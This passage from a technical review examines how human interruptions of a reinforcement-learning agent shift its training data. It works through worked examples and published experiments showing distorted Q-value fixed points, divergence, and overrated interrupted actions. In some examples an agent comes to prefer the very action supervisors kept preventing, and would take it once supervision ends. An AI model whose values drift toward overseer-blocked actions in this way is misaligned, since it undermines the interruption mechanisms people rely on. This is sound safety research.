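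Some of the gap arises because one constant is a very poor approximator for a hundred states. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, shows that a good approximator can do worse. His example has two states with true values of 1 and 1.05. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second, and γ is again 0.99. The approximator has a single parameter w, with feature 1 for the first state and 1.05 + ε for the second. At w = 1, both estimates are right to within ε. Next states in the data follow the target policy, and only p, the share of updates that fall on the first state, varies.

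For ε = 0.001, the fixed-point equation is approximately

[ −0.0152·p + 0.0376·(1 − p) ]·w = −0.0148·p + 0.0370·(1 − p).

The first coefficient on the left is negative because the first state's feature, 1, is less than the average discounted feature of its successor, about 1.015. As p increases, the bracket shrinks and passes through zero near p = 0.711. The right-hand side is small but not zero near that value of p, so w grows without limit. The next table gives some solutions, calculated from the exact coefficients.

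| Share of updates at the first state | Solution w | Estimated values (true values 1 and 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.998 | 1.00 and 1.05 |
| 0.70 | 1.31 | 1.31 and 1.38 |
| 0.71 | 3.68 | 3.68 and 3.86 |
| 0.711 | 10.5 | 10.5 and 11.0 |
| 0.712 | −5.27 | −5.27 and −5.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.93 |

The first row is the on-policy case, where D holds the target policy's own long-run frequencies. For this case, a theorem by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which Kolter restates, limits the error to 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best available approximation. That factor is 100 here, so the limit is loose. Kolter's example shows that no such limit holds for arbitrary data, however small ε is.

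These errors are in the solution itself, which is a separate problem from whether the learner's estimates converge. Kolter concludes that convergence alone does not make an off-policy algorithm good. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the example, a slight penalty on large parameters left the spike in place, but a penalty two or three times as strong removed it.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (Gelada and Bellemare, 2019) cites Kolter for a stronger claim, that the error can be unbounded even when the approximator can represent the values perfectly. Kolter's example does not support this, because it requires some representation error, though a tiny amount is enough. If ε is zero, the two sides of the equation have the same coefficients and w is 1 for every p, except at the single point where both sides are zero. Kolter assumes that ε is above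 zero, and Zhang and colleagues also read the result as requiring some representation error.

### When the target contains a maximum

The formula for the fixed point uses a π given in advance, but Q-learning's greedy target policy changes with the estimates, so P_π depends on w and the equation is no longer linear. If the agent also acts on its estimates, as an ε-greedy agent does, then D depends on w too. Zhang and colleagues write the equation with both dependences. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2026 paper, proves that for a given D, the expected Q-learning update is zero exactly at the solutions of the corresponding weighted equation. Interruptions thus affect where Q-learning can end up by changing D, as they do with a fixed target policy.

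When the target takes a maximum over actions, d can also determine how many solutions there are. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, prove that there is exactly one solution when values are stored in a table and d is fixed and includes every state-action pair. With shared parameters, there may be one, several or none. One of their examples has a single state and two actions that share one parameter, with a greedy target policy and an ε-greedy behaviour policy. When ε is below about 0.1, the only solution ranks the worse action first, and Q-learning converges to it. When ε is higher, there is also a second solution that ranks the actions correctly, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

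In this example, ε does not appear in the rule for computing the target. It changes only how often the agent tries each action, and an interruption scheme changes that too. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) describes a construction by Mehta and Meyn in which several solutions exist even though some setting of the parameters is exactly right.

In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) constructed a four-state problem in which the ranking of actions depends on d. Two of the states are terminal. In the starting state s1, action a1 gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, except for a 1% chance of leading to s2. Action a2 gives a reward of −10 and always leads to s2. In s2, a1 gives −35 and a2 gives 30, and both end the episode. With no discounting, the right choices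 are a1 in s1 and a2 in s2.

The approximator uses one parameter, w1, to estimate the value of a1, which is the good action in s1 and the bad action in s2. The estimate is w1 in s1 and 1.25·w1 in s2. The other two estimates have their own parameters. Santos and colleagues found that the learner chooses correctly in both states only when the share of a1's updates that take place in s1 is between about 0.48 and 0.52. When the share is above about 0.65, the learner chooses wrongly in both states.

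Bootstrapping accounts for one of the two mistakes. Santos and colleagues repeated the calculation with the true optimal values as targets. At a share of 0.7, w1 is then 48.8. The learner chooses wrongly in s2, where it values the costly action at 1.25 × 48.8 = 61 and the good one at 30. It still chooses correctly in s1, because its estimate for a2 there is the true value, 20. When the learner computes its own targets, the inflated value in s2 raises its estimate for a2 in s1 to 51.3. This exceeds w1, now 49.0, so it chooses wrongly in s1 too.

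Santos and colleagues do not consider interruptions, but their update equations also apply to this case. When all four state-action pairs are equally frequent in the data, the learner values a1 at 22.1 and a2 at 20 in s1, and a1 at 27.6 and a2 at 30 in s2, so it prefers the right action in both states. Suppose a supervisor then prevents half of the costly a1 actions in s2 by forcing a2 instead. The share of a1's updates that take place in s1 rises from one half to two thirds. At the new fixed point, the learner values a1 at 44.2 and a2 at 45.2 in s1, and a1 at 55.2 and a2 at 30 in s2. In s2 it now prefers a1, the action that the supervisor was preventing, because the supervisor removed half of the evidence that this action is costly.

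This result is less general than it may seem, for two reasons. Santos and colleagues designed the problem to be sensitive to d by tying together the values of a very good action and a very bad one. They also note that there may be no policy that can produce uniform data in this environment. They argue that the result is still relevant more widely because, in a large problem, an approximator may likewise tie states on the best path to states off it.

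When the agent collects its own data, d and w influence each other. Santos and colleagues trained an agent that explored 5% of the time and kept all its past experience. At first it mostly took a1 in s1, which raised w1. This slowly raised the estimate for a2 in s1, until the agent switched to a2. It then spent more time in s2, where it took the low-reward action, and w1 fell until the agent switched back to a1. The swings shrank as the store of experience filled up, and were larger when the store was small. The agent ended with nearly equal estimates for the two actions in s1 and the wrong ranking in s2. An interruption that shifts d could therefore change the agent's later choices, and so the data it collects even where nobody intervenes.

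### The effect of the data in larger problems

Santos and colleagues also tested neural networks on fixed datasets from six environments. Three were small artificial ones, such as an 8 × 8 grid, and three were standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They generated the data with policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad and from nearly deterministic to completely random. On each dataset, they trained DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates of actions that are rare in the data.

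Datasets that covered state-action pairs more evenly tended to give better policies with both algorithms. In one of the grids, DQN's average value error was 0.05 after training on uniform data, but about 245,000 with the worst type of dataset. No true value in that grid can exceed 10, since the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. For mountain car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the corresponding errors were about 2 and 51.

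Much of this variation could come from state-action pairs that are missing from the data. Santos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments after adding the missing pairs, so that each dataset contained every pair at least once. DQN improved substantially, but both algorithms still did worse as the distribution of the data moved further from that of an optimal policy. If the values were stored in a table and training were unlimited, this difference in distribution would not matter.

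The networks in these experiments were large enough to represent the optimal values exactly, so the compromise in the yard example, where no setting of the parameters could be right, does not explain the result. Santos and colleagues suggest that some distributions keep correct values from spreading backwards from one state to the next during training, but they did not test this explanation separately. None of their datasets contained interruptions. An interruption scheme that always forces the same action would make the data less even in the states where it applies, and less even data tended to go with worse policies in these experiments. Whether the scheme would also move the data further from an optimal policy depends on which action people force.

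## Can interruptions make value estimates diverge?

In the examples so far, interruptions changed the values a learner converged to. A learner's estimates can also grow without limit, even when some setting of its parameters gives exactly the right values. Whether this happens depends on how often each state occurs in the data.

### Two states valued w and 2w

The simplest example has two states. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) credits it to *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). Under the target policy, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states are worth 0. The learner estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

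Let w be 10, γ 0.9 and the learning rate α 0.1. After a step from the first state to the second, the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is 8 more than the estimate of 10, so w rises by 0.8 to 10.8. If w is 10 and the step is instead from the second state to itself, the target is also 18, but the estimate is 20, so the error is −2. The update multiplies this error by the second state's feature, which is 2, so w falls by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. It therefore takes two updates at the second state to undo one at the first.

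In general, if a share d₁ of the updates falls on the first state and a share d₂ on the second, the expected change in w is

α·w·[ d₁(2γ − 1) − 4d₂(1 − γ) ].

The first term comes from the error 2γw − w at the first state. The second comes from the error 2γw − 2w at the second state, multiplied by that state's feature, 2. Because the change is proportional to w, w shrinks towards zero when the bracket is negative and moves away from zero exponentially when it is positive. At γ = 0.9 the bracket is 0.8d₁ − 0.4d₂, so w converges only if the second state receives more than twice as many updates as the first. An agent that follows the target policy easily meets this condition, since it leaves the first state after one step and stays in the second for good.

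The fixed-point formula gives w = 0 here for all frequencies except those that make the bracket zero. Unlike in the yard example, the data therefore don't change the solution, but they do determine whether the learner moves towards it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through the same two states with γ = 0.99 and 99% of the updates at the first state. The learner then moves away from the correct answer, w = 0, unless it starts there.

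Divergence in this example requires the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook. With a table, the second state's estimate would shrink to zero by itself, and the first state's estimate would then do the same. Without bootstrapping, every target would be the actual sum of rewards, 0, and every update would pull w towards it. With on-policy data, nearly all updates would be to the second state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data to explain the success of TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program. TD-Gammon combined bootstrapping with a neural network, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

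### Sending the agent back

The published example contains no interruptions, but they are easy to add. Suppose that at each step in the second state, a human interrupts the agent with probability θ and sends it back to the first. The agent then returns to the second state, so each round trip includes one update at the first state. In the second state, the agent completes an average of (1 − θ)/θ steps before the next interruption, or four at θ = 0.2 and one at θ = 0.5. The forced step leaves w unchanged because the target policy never takes that action.

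At γ = 0.9, learning diverges when (1 − θ)/θ is less than 2, or equivalently when θ exceeds 1/3. With θ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a typical round trip multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, so w is about 37 times as large after a hundred round trips. With θ = 0.2, w shrinks by about 8% per round trip.

For small learning rates, the threshold is θ = 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which falls quickly as γ approaches 1. The last column of the next table applies to a learner that weights its updates by importance sampling.

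| Discount factor γ | Updates needed at the second state for each one at the first | Diverges when θ exceeds | Diverges when θ exceeds, with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 57% | never |
| 0.9 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 24.5 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.999 | 249.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The closest published precedent is a version by Sutton and colleagues in which the target policy always goes right, to the second state, while the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, w diverges. Their learner multiplies each update by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's, so steps to the left are ignored and steps to the right count double. If the interrupted agent used this ratio, which one-step Q-learning does not, its updates in the second state would be multiplied by 1/(1 − θ). This would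 partly make up for the missing updates and raise the threshold to 1/2.

Sutton and colleagues also explain why on-policy learning avoids the problem. An agent that enters a state with a high estimate must eventually leave it, and if the expected reward never comes, the estimate falls. When the agent departs from the target policy, the promise of reward "is excused and need never be fulfilled". An interruption in the second state has the same effect because it removes the agent before experience can correct the estimate, which the learner has already used as a target for the first state.

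Divergence can also make an agent prefer a worse action. Suppose a robot indoors can either finish, for a reward of 1, or go out, for no reward. Outside, it can patrol or stop, which ends the episode, and neither action earns a reward. The robot estimates the value of going out as w and of patrolling as 2w, while finishing and stopping each have their own parameter. At every step outside, a human forces the robot to stop with probability θ. Finishing is the best choice, but if w starts slightly above zero and the robot occasionally goes out, Q-learning makes the same updates to w as before. Once θ exceeds 1/3, w grows past 1 and the robot prefers going out, where it earns nothing. Since safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, θ will eventually cross the corresponding threshold for any γ above 0.5.

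### How much depends on the set-up

The result depends on the learner giving the forced steps no weight. A learner that evaluates its own interrupted behaviour, as Sarsa does, would also learn from them. A forced step from the second state to the first has a target of 0.9w and an estimate of 2w, so at α = 0.1 it lowers w by 22%. One such step per round trip more than cancels the 8% rise from the first state, so this learner converges at every θ. The off-policy target keeps interruptions from affecting values stored in a table, but in this example it makes the learner unstable.

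The factor of 2 between the estimates also matters, and is close to the worst case. If the second estimate were 1.1w instead of 2w, the learner would converge at γ = 0.9 for any θ, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold would rise from 3.9% to 12%. More parameters can also help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues added a second learnable parameter u to the original example, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When both states were updated equally often, the values first grew as if diverging, then converged to zero.

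A target network does not remove the threshold. Suppose the learner fits w fully to each set of targets before refreshing the target network. At θ = 0.5, the two states contribute the same number of usable updates, and each refresh multiplies w by 1.08. The growth still stops at θ = 1/3. Kang also notes that the linear example can diverge with a target network.

A recent theorem narrows the cases in which linear Q-learning can diverge. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 result by Meyn to prove that the expected squared size of w stays bounded under a certain rule for choosing actions. The agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise favours actions with higher estimates, scaling the estimates down when w is large. The algorithm needs no target network, replay or penalty on w. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned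 values are correct.

The behaviour policy in this theorem is the learner's own. In the two-state example, such an agent leaves the second state only when it explores, so a small ε keeps it there long enough for the updates to balance. Interruptions replace this policy with the mixture INT_θ(π), so the theorem no longer applies. The mixture sends the agent back with probability at least θ, however small ε is. The 2025 paper *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that several other behaviour policies would also keep linear Q-learning stable. These policies all favour the actions the learner currently rates highest, but a human who interrupts the agent may force any action.

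### Deep Q-learning on Atari games

For a neural network, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive an approximate formula for how one averaged update changes the whole list of values:

new Q ≈ Q + α·K·D·(targets − Q).

D contains the frequencies of the state-action pairs, as in the fixed-point formula. Each entry of K measures how strongly an update at one pair changes the estimate at another. K is diagonal for a table, but for a network it has many nonzero entries off the diagonal, which change during training. Because K and D multiply each other, a shift in the data matters most where the network generalises strongly.

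Achiam and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the update brings the values closer to the correct ones. For every pair, the total influence of all other pairs on it, weighted by their frequencies, must be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the pair's influence on itself, weighted by its own frequency. At γ = 0.99 this fraction is 1/199. If interruptions make a pair rarer, the condition becomes harder to meet for that pair. But they call the condition extremely restrictive, and ordinary learners often work without meeting it, so researchers can find out how often networks diverge only by running experiments.

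In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings and three replications of each. They varied how targets were computed, the number of reward steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network and the order of replay. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they counted a run as "soft divergence" if its estimates did.

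No run diverged without bound, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, which had no target network, passed the limit of 100. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back into the possible range, much as in the two-state example with the extra parameter. Target networks and double Q-learning both made soft divergence much rarer. Double Q-learning, which combines a target network with a correction for overestimated maxima, passed the limit in only about 10% of runs. A variant with a similar correction that did not bootstrap from the target network passed it in 33% of runs.

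The closest comparison to an interruption is prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large errors more often. Like an interruption scheme, it changes how often experiences are used for updates but not the rule for the target. The strongest prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. This supports the idea that a shift in d alone can destabilise a deep network, and that a target network reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The analogy is loose, though, because prioritised replay favours surprising experiences, while an interruption scheme removes whatever people prevent.

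Bootstrapping later reduced how often plain Q-learning passed the limit, from 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step to 21% when it first added up ten steps of actual rewards. Contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected, the rate for plain Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, although the larger networks played better.

Agents with impossible value estimates tended to play badly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, apparently because the actions kept their ranking. The rate of soft divergence therefore overstates the rate of harmful behaviour.

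Nobody interrupted these agents, and each took a random action only 1% of the time. Their data came from a mixture of their own past policies, which is much closer to the target policy than data from an agent that people interrupt on half of its visits to some state. The absence of unbounded divergence in these agents is therefore weaker evidence about a heavily interrupted learner than about an ordinary one.

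### Stability from normalisation layers

More recent work adds a stabilising element to the network itself. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer separately for each input. They distinguish two possible sources of instability, off-policy data and the network's nonlinearity. Nonlinearity can cause instability even on-policy, so the survey's statement that any two parts of the triad are safe together is too strong for neural networks.

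The off-policy part of the instability depends on how far a change to the parameters moves the estimate at the next state, a, and the estimate at the current state, b. The step's contribution to instability is γab − b². In the two-state example, a step from the first state has a = 2 and b = 1, which gives 2γ − 1. For a given a, the contribution is at most (γa/2)², but in an ordinary network a can be arbitrarily large. Layer normalisation limits the length of the final layer's feature vector to about 1, whatever the data, and so limits a as well. A penalty on the size of the parameters can then offset the remaining instability. Gallici and colleagues prove that with both measures and a sufficiently wide network, temporal-difference learning converges even on off-policy data.

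Halving both features in the two-state example shows why the penalty can work even when θ is unknown. The features become 1/2 and 1, and at γ = 0.9 the bracket is 0.2d₁ − 0.1d₂. The threshold is still θ = 1/3, but the bracket can never exceed 0.2, however often people interrupt. The general bound is (0.9/2)² = 0.2025, so a penalty that subtracts slightly more than 0.2025w from each update makes w shrink at every θ. The penalty does no harm in this example because the correct w is zero. In other tasks it pulls the estimates towards zero, and Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly.

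They tested the method on Baird's 1995 counterexample, a larger problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge. Layer normalisation with a small penalty stabilised learning, and the normalisation accounted for most of the effect. They then built PQN, a version of deep Q-learning that has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer and gathers experience from many parallel copies of the environment. On Atari, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex DQN variant, and reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. Layer normalisation stabilised learning without the penalty in every environment they tried except Baird's counterexample.

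PQN is still off-policy, and at the start of training its actions are completely random, so the method copes with some mismatch between behaviour and target. Later, its data come from its current policy with a little exploration, which makes learning easier. Interruptions would remove part of that advantage. They would also affect PQN's data sooner than DQN's, because DQN's large replay buffer retains experience from early in training, when θ is low, while PQN soon discards old experience.

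Batch normalisation, which rescales each input using statistics of the data, is less reliable. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) notes that CrossQ, another algorithm without a target network, achieves excellent results with a form of batch normalisation, but the study also identifies configurations that cause divergence. Interruptions can shift the statistics that batch normalisation relies on. Layer normalisation uses only the input itself, so it is the safer choice for an interrupted learner.

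Researchers still disagree about how broadly such remedies work. In a June 2026 discussion of learning from fixed datasets, Kang recommends abandoning bootstrapping and cites experiments from 2021 in which neural networks showed the same instability even with partly pretrained features. An interrupted agent that keeps collecting data is better off than one with a fixed dataset, but its situation becomes more like the fixed-dataset case as θ approaches 1, because it controls less of what it sees.

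Interruptions are therefore unlikely to cause unbounded divergence in a deep Q-learner with layer normalisation or a target network. Temporary overestimates are more plausible, especially with γ near 1, one-step targets and frequent interruptions in the states where further experience would have corrected the estimates. A linear learner with few features and no penalty is at greater risk. In all these cases the designer can detect the problem, because with rewards between −1 and 1 any estimate beyond 1/(1 − γ) in size must be wrong. This check doesn't detect the distorted compromises in the yard example, because their values look plausible. Layer normalisation doesn't remove those compromises, because even if it makes the learner converge, the fixed point still depends on d.

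## What happens to the values of states and actions that interruptions keep out of the data?

If people reliably stop an agent from taking some action in some state, that state-action pair may never appear in the data, so no update corrects its value. A table then keeps the pair's initial value. A function approximator computes a value for the missing pair from parameters fitted to other pairs, and Q-learning may use that value in its targets.

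### An error that starts where there are no data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem extrapolation error, in which the learner gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are missing from its data. The error enters through the target when the target policy picks an action in s′ that is rare or absent in the data, because the update then relies on an estimate that experience has hardly corrected.

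They trace the error to three sources. The first is absent data, which can make the estimate for a state-action pair arbitrarily bad if the data contain nothing similar. The second is model bias, which arises because the learner averages over the next states in its log, and their proportions may differ from those the environment would produce in the long run. For example, if an action causes an accident half of the time and the agent has managed to execute it only three times, there is a one in eight chance that the log shows no accident. The third is training mismatch, the weighting by frequency that distorted the estimates in the yard example, which can make the fit poor for the pairs that the current policy would choose.

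An interruption scheme with θ close to 1 makes some state-action pairs very rare in the data or removes them, which adds two sources of error, absent data and model bias. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that changing the weights in the loss can't fix this, since no weight can make up for a missing pair.

In an invented example, a robot carrying a load arrives at a ramp and chooses speed 1, 2 or 3. Speeds 1 and 2 earn rewards of 1 and 2. At speed 3 the load falls off, for a reward of −4. The robot estimates the value of speed v as w·v, and adds a separate parameter u if v is 3. With w = 1 and u = −7, all three estimates are correct. Both parameters start at 0. Whenever the robot selects speed 3, a supervisor brakes it to speed 1, so the log contains only speeds 1 and 2. Learning from this log brings w to 1 and leaves u at 0. The robot then estimates the value of speed 3 as 3, which is higher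 than its estimates for speeds 1 and 2.

The robot reaches the ramp from a hall through a corridor. In the hall it can also take a lift, which earns 2 and ends the episode. The moves towards the ramp earn nothing, γ is 0.9, and the hall and the corridor have their own table entries. The target for driving on from the corridor includes the maximum learned value over speeds on the ramp, which is 3, so the value of driving on settles at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The value of entering the corridor from the hall then settles at 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. The correct values are 1.8 and 1.62, so the robot should take the lift, but it heads for the ramp because 2.43 is greater than 2.

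It may have driven down that corridor ten thousand times. Further trips don't help, because each produces the same target of 2.7. Every estimate for a pair in the log matches its target, so a designer who checks the training error will find that it is zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the same sequence for learning from fixed datasets. Maximisation selects an overestimated value, and bootstrapping then propagates the error. Extrapolation can also produce underestimates, and if the robot had rated speed 3 too low, that error would not have affected the maximum. But among many untried actions, some estimates are likely to be too high, and maximisation selects those.

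Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed set of data converges to the optimal values of a slightly different environment, in which any action missing from the data for a given state ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value of its table entry. If the table starts at 0, speed 3 would therefore keep a value of 0, and the robot would take the lift. The designer can choose a cautious initial value. With shared parameters, the estimate for speed 3 also starts at 0, but it rises to 3 as the robot learns about speeds 1 and 2.

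### How an agent normally finds out

Without the supervisor, the robot would soon correct the error. It would drive at speed 3 because its estimate for that speed is highest, lose its load and lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that extrapolation error may even be useful to an agent that gathers its own data, because an overestimate leads the agent to situations where it has little data, and the new data correct the estimate. An agent that can't collect new data never makes this correction.

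An interruption removes the update that would have corrected the value of the interrupted action. Suppose the robot selects speed 3, the supervisor brakes, and the log records speed 1 with a reward of 1. The record is accurate, and the update for speed 1 is correct. But the robot has learned nothing about speed 3, so it selects that speed again on the next visit.

If θ is below 1, the robot completes some tries. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.01 and that the other updates hold w at 1. Each completed try then moves u by 1% of the remaining distance to −7, and after 16 completed tries the robot rates speed 3 below speed 2. This takes about 160 visits to the ramp at θ = 0.9 and about 1,600 at θ = 0.99, and it never happens at θ = 1.

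The agent still tries an overrated action far more often than an underrated one, because it chooses the overrated action even when it is not exploring. Under the first of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the agent tries the overrated action about 2,000 times in a million visits, compared with 3.6 times for the unfavoured action considered earlier.

Most of those 2,000 chances come early, when θ is low. The first 80 visits provide 16 chances, but around the millionth visit it takes about 16,000 visits to get that many. An initial overestimate should therefore disappear quickly. The danger is that updates to other pairs will distort an estimate later, when the agent has few chances to correct it.

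While the supervisor keeps braking, the mistake lowers the robot's return but does no damage. The robot gets a discounted return of 0.81 per episode on the ramp, where the lift would have given it 2. Safe interruptibility is about how the agent would act once the supervision ends. Here, the robot would drive at speed 3, and its episodes would be worth 0.81 × (−4) = −3.24 until it had dropped enough loads to learn better.

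### Two agents that learn from the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect of losing self-correction altogether. Their main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Its actions are continuous, so the learner, an algorithm called DDPG, trains a second network to propose the action with the highest estimated value instead of comparing all of them. They trained such a learner in three ways, never letting it act during training:

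- on all the data from the million-step training run of another agent, which had added a lot of random noise to its actions so that the data would be varied;
- on a million steps collected by an expert, an agent that had already finished training;
- concurrently with another agent, with both learning from the same store of experience and only the other agent adding to it.

In all three cases, the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. With the expert's data, it soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, because it overrated them, and its estimates diverged. Its estimates were unstable even with the varied data.

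The concurrent experiment is the most informative of the three because it holds so much constant. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same experience, but they started with different parameters. Their performance differed greatly in every trial, and only the agent that acted had stable estimates. The data it collected contained many corrections to its own mistakes, but none to the different mistakes the other agent made.

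The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) took a partly trained DQN agent for each of nine Atari games and had it collect ten million further steps. Standard off-policy algorithms trained on these data generally played worse than the agent that had produced them. The paper notes that an agent able to act could reduce the error by "simply attempting the action", which happens naturally as long as the behaviour policy is similar to the target policy. It contrasts this result with work by Agarwal and colleagues, in which such algorithms did well when they learned from all 50 million steps of an agent's training history. Data from many different policies can thus partly make up for being unable to correct errors by acting.

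### The tandem study

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed the concurrent experiment into a systematic study in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

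In the tandem set-up, two agents start with different random parameters and receive the same batches of experience in the same order. The active agent plays the game, and the passive agent plays only when the researchers test it. Both use Double DQN, a form of the double Q-learning described above. A full run has 200 rounds of a million steps each.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that, across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for their active twins. The same happened in smaller control tasks and with a different type of agent. The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, and less similar values to the others. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly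 overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

#### The same targets do not give the same values

A passive agent computes its targets from its own flawed estimates, so this bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of its poor performance. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the targets computed by the active one. Both networks then received the same inputs and the same sequence of targets, and the active network learned to play well from them. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, which has only three actions and where many choices have no lasting consequences. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

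This is the study's most troubling result for an interrupted learner. Off-policy learning is supposed to help because interruptions don't change the rule for computing targets. Here the passive network was trained with the right rule and with the same target values that a successful learner had used. But those targets covered only the actions in the data, and the passive network had to choose among all actions.

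#### A good network that gets worse

In a variant called the forked tandem, an agent first trains normally, and the researchers then copy its network. The original keeps playing but stops learning, while the copy trains on the original's games. The copy starts as a competent player, and its data come from the same policy it starts with, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

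Freezing the store of experience instead of the policy led to a similar but slower decline. The frozen store held data from the many slightly different policies the agent had passed through, so it probably covered more actions. In another variant, the researchers let the original keep learning but reset it to its state at the fork after every million steps. This produced more varied data than a single frozen policy did, and the copy did better, though not clearly better than with the frozen store.

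The maximum in Q-learning does not explain the decline. The copy collapsed just as badly when it learned with Sarsa, which only required it to evaluate the policy that produced its data. It also collapsed when Ostrovski and colleagues replaced bootstrapping with regression on the rewards that had followed each action. The regression's error on the data became small, but its estimates were poor for actions that the original rarely took. Some of these estimates were too high, and an agent that takes the highest-valued action will end up choosing such actions. A copy that started the regression from fresh random parameters also predicted the rewards well but never played better than chance.

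This failure can occur even when every prediction about the observed data is accurate, as in the ramp example. Unlike the failure caused by the deadly triad, it doesn't require bootstrapping or divergence.

The fork is the closest of these experiments to late training under a rising θ, when an agent with good values gradually loses the chance to check some of them. It suggests that such values may not stay good without those checks. But the fork is a far harsher change, because the copy loses its influence over the data in every state at once.

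#### What narrows the gap

Several variations support the explanation that the data contain too few examples of some actions, so the network estimates their values badly. The passive agent did better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions. Making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose made no substantial difference, but such repeats add no new actions to the data. So an interruption policy may help or hurt coverage, depending on whether it executes actions that the agent would otherwise neglect.

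Giving the passive agent a larger store of experience mostly delayed its decline. Extra updates on the same data made its performance worse, which rules out insufficient training as the cause. A better optimiser helped both agents but didn't change the gap between them.

When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's values for all actions, including those not taken, the gap shrank greatly. It closed in some games but, surprisingly, remained in others. This is strong evidence that missing information about other actions accounts for much of the failure, but it doesn't explain the gap that remained.

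The gap also depended on the network's shape. In small control tasks such as balancing a pole, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper networks a larger one. The proposed explanation is that a wide network has less need to generalise to actions it has rarely seen, while a deep one may favour simple solutions that generalise too much. The paper acknowledges that the explanation for deep networks is speculation.

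In another test, the passive agent used the first layers of the active agent's network and trained only the remaining ones. The more layers it shared, the better it played. When it trained only the last of the five layers, which is linear, it matched the active agent. In the forked version, training only the last layer also largely prevented the decline, but performance collapsed almost equally badly in all the other configurations.

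This does not make linear learners safe in general. The robot's estimate on the ramp is linear in its parameters and is still wrong. The last layer in the tandem experiment used features that another agent had learned by acting. Those features already separated the situations that mattered, but an interrupted agent has no uninterrupted agent to take its features from.

### How much of its own data does an agent need?

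Unlike the passive agents, which contributed nothing to their training data, an interrupted agent still chooses most of its own actions. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned, and they controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the data. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more frequent takeovers on five tasks with a real robot arm. With an established training method, people controlled 47% of the steps on average.

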